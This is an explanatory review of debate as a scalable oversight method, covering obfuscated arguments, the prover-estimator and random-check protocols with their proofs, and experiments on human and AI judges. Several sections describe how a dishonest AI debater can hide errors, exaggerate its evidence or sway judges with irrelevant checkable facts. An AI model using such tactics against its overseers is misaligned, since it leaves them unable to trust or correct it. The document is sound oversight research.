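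A judge would find claims of this form odd. In ordinary language, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats the process until it is either defending something true or has made so many unchallenged false claims that the false answer is easy to support.

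In the list example, an opponent who could add would spot the false sum. Here, the liar deliberately splits its argument at points where neither debater knows the answer, so an opponent with the same knowledge can't help the judge.

### How serious the problem looked

Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They had not found a way to fix the problem. They had earlier hoped that debaters could establish the conclusion of an enormous argument in a few well-chosen steps, but now called this overly optimistic. They expected many important decisions to depend on arguments too large or too fragile to verify by debate.

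The evidence was weaker than these conclusions suggest. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had written several obfuscated arguments and judged by eye that they would work, but said that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" it. She was pessimistic herself but did not think others should necessarily be convinced. A commenter asked whether the team had tried the arguments on other experts and was told that they had not done so systematically. Irving, who had worked on the 2019 experiments, said in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that research on debate had not yet reduced many of the major uncertainties. He had also come to think that judges must be able to speak during a debate, to ask questions and reveal misunderstandings.

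Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, gave several reasons not to be discouraged. The puzzles sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics, and perhaps experts could refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. The debaters also could not test predictions against experiments, which might have exposed some of the false claims. Ngo also thought OpenAI was asking too much by trying to extract everything a model knows, since reliable access to part of it would already be useful. His point about experiments is strongest for claims with observable consequences. Expertise is less certain to help, because a dishonest debater with more expertise can also split its argument at harder questions.

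A commenter suggested that the honest debater could argue that the opponent's whole argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the honest debater's reasons might be intuitions, such as a feeling that a certain approach to a physics problem gets messy, which are hard to defend to someone who has never solved such a problem. Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and quote from each other's. This would work only for arguments short enough to write out. In January 2021, Shah said in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* that he was unsure whether the problem would arise much in practice.

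Later experience has not settled how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports no significant trouble with them in debates where people could quote evidence and talk with the judge, but leaves open whether they would cause trouble on harder questions. Buhl and colleagues still treat obfuscation as the main way a debate could fail to reach the answer that examining the whole argument would give.

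Barnes and Christiano's remaining hope for debate was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. An honest debater could then choose an argument whose weak points both sides know, as with the proof about RSA-2048, and its opponent's failure to name a mistake would be some evidence that the argument is sound. The honest debater might also look for several independent lines of evidence, so that its case could survive a hidden error in one of them. This approach works only if the true answer has an argument of the restricted class and the judge can recognise it as one. Later protocols solve the problem for some questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, if the argument meets certain stability conditions.

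## Protocols proved to reward honest justification

Barnes and Christiano hope to find a safer class of arguments, which is partly a mathematical problem. If the rules of a debate and the abilities of the debaters and the judge are specified precisely, we can prove which strategies win. The protocols below settle Demski's first question with a rule that a debater loses if it refuses to support its claims. The proofs then address whether true supporting claims beat false ones and how much work the honest debater has to do.

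### Debaters with unlimited computing power

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate with complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time and memory needed to answer them. Their judge works in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge only reads an answer and its proof, it can settle the questions in the class NP, whose correct answers have short proofs. If it instead watches a debate between perfect players, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer takes.

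A game with switches shows why an opponent helps so much. Alice and Bob take turns setting 100 switches on or off, and a formula that the judge can evaluate then determines the winner. The question is whether Alice can win whatever Bob does. A written proof that she can might have to cover all 2^50 ways of setting Bob's switches, about a quadrillion. In a debate, Alice says she can win, Bob says she cannot, and they play the game once. Alice wins with perfect play if she can force a win, and otherwise Bob can stop her. Theorists can turn every PSPACE question into a game of this kind.

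The debate can also work like the list example. Alice states what the computer's memory held halfway through a long computation, Bob says which half contains an error, and they keep halving until one step is left for the judge to check. A computation with a billion steps takes about thirty rounds.

Both versions depend on perfect play. Bob may be sure that the result is wrong without knowing which half contains the error, and he may have to run the whole computation to find out. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to do this, so it does not protect against obfuscated arguments when both debaters have only ordinary computing power.

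### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed a protocol in which the honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem requires. The basic version has three steps.

1. Alice writes out every step of the work that leads to her answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

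To defend 91 as the sum of the eight numbers, Alice would have to write out all seven additions. At least one must be wrong, for example 2 + 40 = 41. Bob can redo the additions, find the error and point to it, and the judge then adds 2 and 40. Alice cannot hide the error in a step that Bob cannot evaluate, because every step has to be simple enough for the judge. Bob therefore wins even if Alice has unlimited computing power. This is close to the version of debate Demski found easier to believe in, where AI systems explain their answers in full, except that the judge does not have to read the full explanation.

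The steps can include matters of judgment. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to collect the studies, discard any with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse those. People decide whether a flaw is clear. During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge asks them. After training, developers accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, and no person takes part in the debate.

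The paper models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. This is why the protocol needs an opponent. By a 1992 theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any correct answer in PSPACE, but the method relies on rewriting the whole question as algebra. Nobody can rewrite a person's judgment that way, and the theorem fails when the computation includes a black box, whereas competition between two debaters still works.

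In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the one-bit result of each of the *s* elementary operations in a computation, and Bob gives the position of an error. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then the disputed result and its two inputs. For a billion operations, the judge therefore reads at most 33 bits. The researchers also proved that if every bit of an *n*-bit question can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most a few bits. But the debaters in the general result again have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the judge could read so little if that power were limited.

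### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the 2024 paper also gives a version for uncertain judgments. Alice states the probability that a person would see a flaw, say 75%. She and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then add the two and keep the fractional part. Neither can control the result if the other picks at random. If the result is 0.75 or less, the analysis treats the study as flawed, and otherwise as sound. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then polls people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

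A poll cannot detect very small errors, and a dishonest Alice could make one at every step. The theorem therefore requires the analysis to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of individual judgments change by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K* × ε.

An average easily meets this condition. If 100 people answer a question and each person's chance of saying yes rises by one percentage point, the expected share of yes answers also rises by one point. Whether the number of yes answers is odd or even is much more sensitive to small errors. If each of the 100 answers has an independent 1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the odd-or-even result is wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered it almost meaningless to ask such a question about people's opinions.

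Under this condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The theorem shows that the number of judgments needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the analysis. However, with the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute takes about 20 million judgments even when *K* is 1, so nobody could run the protocol as written.

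Both versions also require Alice to write out an argument that people could check step by step, and that argument may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that learned efficient shortcuts in training. The model might solve a problem in a few steps, but justifying the shortcuts to a person could take about as many steps as there are items in its training data.

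An obvious remedy is to explain only the disputed step. Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If Alice instead writes out her own reasoning and explains only the one step Bob picks, she writes 2,000. But this brings back the obfuscated arguments problem, because her reasoning can now include steps that neither debater knows how to evaluate, and Bob may not know which one to pick.

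### Estimating doubt instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes Alice the prover and Bob the estimator, and it no longer requires Bob to find the error.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller claims.
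3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. Alice gains points if these imply that his previous estimate was wrong in the direction she said, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with that claim.
6. At the end, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's next estimate in the scoring.

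Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw based on Bob's first probability. Bob loses whatever she gains. In the original game, Bob chose where to continue and had to know where the error was. Here Alice chooses, and she has to show that Bob's doubts are in the wrong place.

For example, suppose Alice defends a false answer with an obfuscated argument of 100 steps, one of them false. Bob says that the answer is false and gives each step a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because exactly one of the 100 steps is false. Alice can only pick a step at random. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points in the 99 cases where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is false, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob has not found the false step.

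The proof extends this to any strategy that Alice might use. For each one, Bob can choose probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth well enough to profit. The proof constructs his strategy by repeatedly finding a test that would expose his current estimates and adjusting them until no such test remains. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out this construction. It only shows that a suitable Bob exists and puts an upper limit on the computing power he needs. That limit includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. With ten claims the factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

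### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can also use the same small doubts to defeat a true answer. If all 100 of Alice's steps are true, Bob can give each one a 99% chance and say that the conclusion is false. Each estimate is nearly right, so Alice gains only 0.01 points by exposing the error in one. The protocol therefore needs honest arguments that hold up despite small doubts about each step.

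The condition is called ρ-stability. If each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument in which all 100 steps must hold has a ρ of 100.

In the paper's example of a more stable argument, a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. With 99 studies, 66 are favourable, and the majority disappears only if 17 of those are wrong. In a debate about this with one split, scored for a ρ of 4, the starting reward is 1/16 of a point and the final reward is up to one point. Bob saves the 1/16, or about 0.06, by denying at the start that the drug works. To stay consistent, he then has to imply that 17 of the 66 studies are wrong, so he must doubt them by about 26% on average. Alice picks one that he doubts at least that much, the judge confirms it,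 and she gains at least 0.26, so Bob would have done better to tell the truth. If the conclusion had required all 66 studies to be right, he could have doubted each by only 1.5% and gained overall.

A true answer may therefore lose if the argument is unstable, so debate needs stability to be useful. A false answer gains nothing whether or not the argument is stable. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which created an error in the main theorem. Co-authors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

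The guarantee holds on average over many questions. It applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob finds the best reply to it. In training, this would mean updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. If both are close enough to this equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is now a small number that the developer chooses.

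With a ρ of 4, three levels of splitting and an ε of 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but each debater's average score has to be within about 0.00004 points of the best it could achieve. Alice must also be able to give a stable argument, and answer every claim in it correctly, on all but about one question in 25,600.

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the protocol. She praised the technical work but called the paper's title "a bit misleading", and she did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling an honest long argument from an obfuscated one, and the new protocol may reject both. It excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. By her account, it does not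 solve the examples that she and Christiano published in 2020.

She would have liked a protocol that recognises when the debaters could easily tell which part of an argument is flawed. The proof that RSA-2048 is composite is long and depends on every step, but mathematicians can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. Irving agreed with her comment. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

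Irving also thought the paper was not explicit enough about its assumption that Bob knows what Alice knows. Two copies of one model may satisfy this assumption, especially if Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot rebut.

### Checking a random part of the argument

The three researchers who had corrected the theorem also published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) again has Bob choose which claim to pursue, but lets him choose at random.

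In their example, an AI agent called Alice has written a social science paper, and someone asks whether one of her statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers on the subject and Alice says that 66 meet this standard. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 reports are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or slightly more than one in four, of picking a false report.

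If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false report could give her a majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that report. The new protocol lets him win at once by showing that one error would overturn Alice's conclusion.

| Papers Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | False reports if the claim is false, at least | Chance that one random check finds a false report, at least | Sensitivity |
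|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from an older branch of complexity theory. For a true and complete set of reports, it is the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. If the debaters agree on a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers.

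The full protocol works as follows.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into smaller claims and says whether each is true. Her reports must lead to her answer under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice has to defend her report about it in the same way.
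5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the one claim that remains. Alice wins if her report about it is right.

For a majority vote, Bob gives the same chance to every paper that Alice says supports her. Under other rules, the chances must differ. Suppose an assumption is justified only if one key experiment was sound and a majority of the 99 papers support it. Alice says that the experiment was sound and that 66 papers support the assumption. Her conclusion fails if she is wrong about the experiment or about 17 of those 66 papers.

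Bob gives each report a weight and checks one report, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The weights of any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1, and Bob makes the total weight as small as he can within that rule. Here the experiment gets a weight of 1 and each paper gets 1/17, for a total of about 4.9, which is called the sensitivity. Bob therefore checks the experiment about 20% of the time and a paper about 80% of the time. If Alice's errors are big enough to overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 20% chance of picking a false report, whether the errors are in the experiment or the papers.

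The proof of the general case uses the same reasoning. If Alice's answer is wrong but follows from her reports, correcting her false reports would overturn it, so their combined weight is at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false report with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend another false claim at the next level, where the same argument applies. After *d* levels, the probability that she is still defending a false claim, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρ^*d*.

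With a limit of 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of exposing it. If each claim splits into 99, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom level, and the judge has to check only about 190 of them. In each run, Alice commits to three sets of 99 reports.

A developer can raise the limit to permit more fragile arguments, but the number of runs needed rises quickly. With a limit of 10, the same assurance would take about 3,000 runs.

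### When honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he may have to learn a new one whenever she changes hers. Here he follows the same instructions against every opponent. He needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to calculate the weights, but he does not have to judge whether any individual report is true.

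Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is best whatever the other does. If Alice's answer is right and she knows a sufficiently stable argument for it, she wins every run by reporting truthfully. If her answer is wrong, Bob exposes it with near certainty over enough runs by following the instructions. Both results hold for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training.

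The guarantee for Alice depends on her having a stable argument. Suppose the true number of supporting papers is 60. The assumption is justified, but Alice loses at once if she reports honestly, because her report has a sensitivity of 5.5 and the limit is 4. If she says 66 instead, only six of her reports are false, and a single random check exposes her 1 time in 11. Even eleven runs would expose her only about 65% of the time, so she still does better by exaggerating than by telling the truth.

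The answer to Demski's second question is therefore that the protocol rewards honest justification when the evidence is strong enough. When a true answer has only fragile support, a debater may gain by making the support look stronger than it is. The theorem about Bob does not rule this out, because it concerns wrong answers, not false reports that support right ones.

### Why a better protocol would need different assumptions

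Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better with the same information. They imagined that an honest Bob and the judge work together, see Alice's entire tree of claims, and can choose each check based on the earlier ones. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two bottom-level claims duplicate each other, some set of changes to the bottom-level answers would reverse the conclusion, yet Bob and the judge would have at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of examining any of the changed answers with *m* checks.

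When there are three levels and every split has a sensitivity of 4, Bob and the judge would need at least 58 checks to be right 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false. The protocol uses 190, about 3.3 times that minimum.

This lower bound counts the claims Bob examines as well as those the judge examines. Under the 2024 protocol, the judge would check only one claim, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 and Bob look through them.

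The bound also assumes that human judgment is a black box. Understanding how people reach their judgments might allow a better protocol, much as algebra does for ordinary computations, but Li and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. They also suggested drawing on Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol hardly uses. An expert who can immediately see which lemma is wrong does not have to search at random, and Barnes wanted a protocol to exploit this ability.

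In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They instead construct proofs in which a single model convinces a checker, even though the computation relies on human judgment or another outside source. They too need an extra assumption, either that the result survives errors in a small share of the judgments, which is a special case of low sensitivity, or that the source of the judgments has a particular algebraic structure.

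### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs for all these protocols assume that the final judgment is correct, or at least correct on average. The version for uncertain judgments allows for disagreement between people, but not for an error that most of them share. One commenter on the prover-estimator post imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable. Alice could steer the debate towards such claims, forcing Bob to contradict either the judge or himself. Brown-Cohen and Irving had proposed debate as a shortcut to the conclusion people would reach if they judged every part of a huge argument. Irving replied to the commenter that systematic bias can make that conclusion wrong even without debate.

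Even occasional random mistakes by the judge make the random-check protocol less reliable. Suppose the judge rejects 2% of true bottom-level claims, independently in each run. An honest Alice would get through 190 runs without a rejection only about 2% of the time, so a single rejection would no longer prove a lie. She should expect about four rejections, while a liar who is as hard to catch as the rules allow should expect about seven. Telling the two apart reliably would take many more than 190 runs.

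The judge also has to approve the rule that connects the smaller claims to the larger one. Bob can show that Alice has misreported the literature, but if most published papers share a mistake, a majority vote among them gives the wrong answer even when Alice reports them all accurately.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested independent pieces of evidence as one source of stability, and asked whether a judge shown three pieces could tell if they were independent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the hope that questions fall into two groups. Mathematical claims, which need every step to be right, could go to a program that checks proofs, and debate could handle scientific claims that rest on many uncertain observations. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to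 translate a language without ever seeing a translation. The model may know what a sentence means but have no compact, stable argument for it.

Proving that a strategy is best also doesn't show that training will produce it. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person roughly one to three weeks and involve no value judgments. Their argument that the agent will not sabotage the research rests on four claims.

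1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors in the agent's work.

The proofs support the second claim, but how strongly depends on the scoring. In the random-check protocol with a limit of 4 and three levels, Alice wins every run when she is honest and may win as many as 63 out of 64 when she lies. If developers reward each run separately, an agent whose win rate is within one percentage point of the best possible could be lying on up to 64% of questions. If the reward instead depends on surviving 190 runs about the same answer, an agent equally close to the best possible rate could be lying on only about 1%.

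A debater that never lies can win with a correct answer and still choose which truths to convey to the judge, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

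## Experiments on how judges use checkable and uncheckable claims

The proofs assume a judge who checks one small claim and draws the right conclusion from the result. Since 2022, researchers have tested how people and AI models acting as judges handle claims they can and cannot check. The debaters in the experiments below argued as instructed and were not trained on the judge's verdicts.

Most of these experiments measure the judge's accuracy, but Demski's first question is how much more often a debater wins when it justifies its claims. Accuracy and this gain can diverge, as they do when a judge trusts the first answer with or without a split. To measure the gain, an experimenter has to compare how often the same answer wins with and without a justification.

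### Quotations the judge can trust

The first experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed human judges debates of one or two turns about such questions and gave them limited time to read the text. The debates did not make these judges more accurate, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024).

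A year later, Michael and other researchers got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They hid the whole story from the judge and gave it to skilled human debaters, who could include verified quotations from it in their arguments. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person with no opponent argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The researchers thought debate had worked this time because the debates were longer, the judge could ask questions, and the judge knew much less than the debaters.

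Like the sellers in Milgrom's model, a debater can hold back evidence that would hurt its case. Many of the judges' mistakes in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the passage that the other side left out. Sam Bowman, another of the researchers, also argued in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that if training rewards debaters for winning, requiring them to back factual claims with evidence should stop them from making things up.

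Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the design with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without a debate. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether it appeared in the hidden text. At first, the AI judges tended to ignore verified quotations in favour of unverified ones, so a debater would have gained little by finding a real quotation instead of inventing one. The researchers had to reword the judges' instructions to correct this. The AI judges also preferred longer arguments, and some changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The researchers therefore limited the length of the arguments and averaged the verdicts over both orders.

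Dan Valentine, who worked on these experiments, said the team also had GPT-4 judge the transcripts of the 2023 debates between people. He reported that GPT-4 was more accurate, and agreed with the human judges much more often, after debates than after consultancies. But these debaters had written for a human judge, and Valentine expected them to try stranger tactics if they knew the judge was an AI model.

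These figures all measure accuracy, not how many extra debates a debater won by quoting. The rules also let debaters ignore each other's claims, unlike the rules that Barnes and her colleagues had settled on at OpenAI. Michael and colleagues suggested that future judges could announce their own norms, for example that they would penalise lies as heavily as possible or that debaters must answer every claim, but still wanted debaters to write freely and the judge to rule on the whole transcript. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

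### When the judge can see the whole problem

When the judge cannot see the story, a debate can help simply because the debaters find the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore included tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. Weaker AI models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involved images. Debate beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the text, but the results were mixed when nothing was hidden.

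Randomly assigning consultants an answer to defend makes consultancy look worse, because they have to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal removed this handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its own solution. A second, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge sees the same solution and the proposer's defence, but nothing from a critic.

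The researchers used 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and draw the correct grid. They tried five pairings of stronger debaters with a weaker judge. Their main metric, macro-F1, averages two scores, one for how well the judge recognises correct solutions and one for how well it recognises wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge verified, consultancy | Judge verified, debate |
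|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other three pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

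Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps under two conditions. One is that the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was less than one point better than the judge or slightly worse. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, so that alone is not enough.

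The other condition is that the judge has to verify the critic's claims. Suppose the critic says that a program returns 41 when it should add 2 and 40. The judge can verify this by working through the program with those two numbers, or can treat it as testimony, noting only that the critic disagrees with the proposer and deciding which of them to believe. The last two columns of the table show how often judges did their own working when they reached a correct verdict, in samples of 51 to 89 transcripts. With a critic in the debate, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking.

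Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. When the researchers gave the first pairing's debates to a judge as large as the debaters, the consultancy score rose from about 69 to 81, while the debate score stayed at about 84. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3, which suggests that the critic had mainly supplied judgment that the smaller judge lacked.

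The gain from debate also depended on the judge's instructions. Originally, the judge was instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure for this pairing. Under the original instructions, the judge had sometimes invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and overruled two debaters who were right.

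### How much the arguments added

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later speeches. Unlike a critic, a second consultant made no clear difference in one pairing and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points in another.

The study measures accuracy, but it also gives some indication of what a debater gains by justifying its claims. With no critic present, the proposer's explanation made the judge more likely to approve the solution, whether it was right or wrong. A proposer rewarded for approval would therefore gain by explaining itself, but this gives it no reason to be honest. Once the critic had spoken, further explanation rarely changed the verdict. Elasky and colleagues note that later speeches might still be useful in training, which they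 did not test.

The critic in these experiments had no reason to mislead the judge. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the results, objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Most of the critic's mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions, so the judge could usually rely on its objections. A critic rewarded only for defeating the proposer would have a reason to attack even correct solutions, which would raise the false-alarm rate and make its objections weaker evidence of an error.

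The same commenter questioned the use of macro-F1. Debate could raise this score just by making an overly generous judge stricter. For example, if half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random has 50% accuracy however many it approves, but its macro-F1 is 50 if it approves half of them and only about 40 if it approves 90%. Increased strictness cannot be the whole explanation here, because on its own it would also make the judge reject more correct solutions.

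The hidden tests can be wrong too. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges approve 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge approved them, and the benchmark counted the judge as wrong. An automated review found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

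### A few checks can be worse than none

Judges can often check some claims but not all. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment that varied the number of checks a judge could make. An AI model wrote descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could not see the description, but could ask another model whether it supported a particular claim and get the answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

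| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The figure for 20 checks comes from 39 debates, and each of the other figures comes from 318. The judge did better with no checks than with one, two or five, and the transcripts show two main reasons.

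In some debates, the checking model wrongly contradicted the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said the government had paid, but it did not mention a dispute. The checking model should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which damaged the honest side's case. Such mistakes accounted for about 60% of the cases in which the larger judge ruled correctly without checks but incorrectly with them.

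In others, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case. This accounted for about 80% of such cases with the smaller judge. A true claim that either side could have made does not help the judge decide between them, as the Bayes calculation shows. But a judge who gives credit for any confirmed claim rewards a dishonest debater for adding true, checkable facts that do not support its answer.

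The experiment measured how often the judge was wrong, but did not compare debaters who offered such facts with debaters who didn't. It also had no condition in which the judge chose between the answers without a debate, so the 98% accuracy with no checks may be partly because the wrong answers were easy to recognise.

### How much a passed check is worth

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when a person can rely on a few checks. They studied consultancy, in which one person questions one AI model. The person rejects the claim after a single failed check and accepts it only when enough checks have passed. Explanations that the person cannot check may suggest what to ask next, but they do not count towards acceptance.

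Each check needs a known limit, *q*, on the chance that a false claim would pass it if the person made no mistakes, however cleverly the model answers. The person carries out the check correctly with probability at least *c*. A false claim is caught with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so its chance of passing is at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this figure. The person accepts a claim only once the evidence reaches 20, which keeps the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%.

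In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an AI model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, picks one at random and checks it against the records. If only one of 20 requirements fails, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would then need 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding it, nearly three times as many as checking the whole list. Random checks save effort only if a false claim is fairly likely to fail each one.

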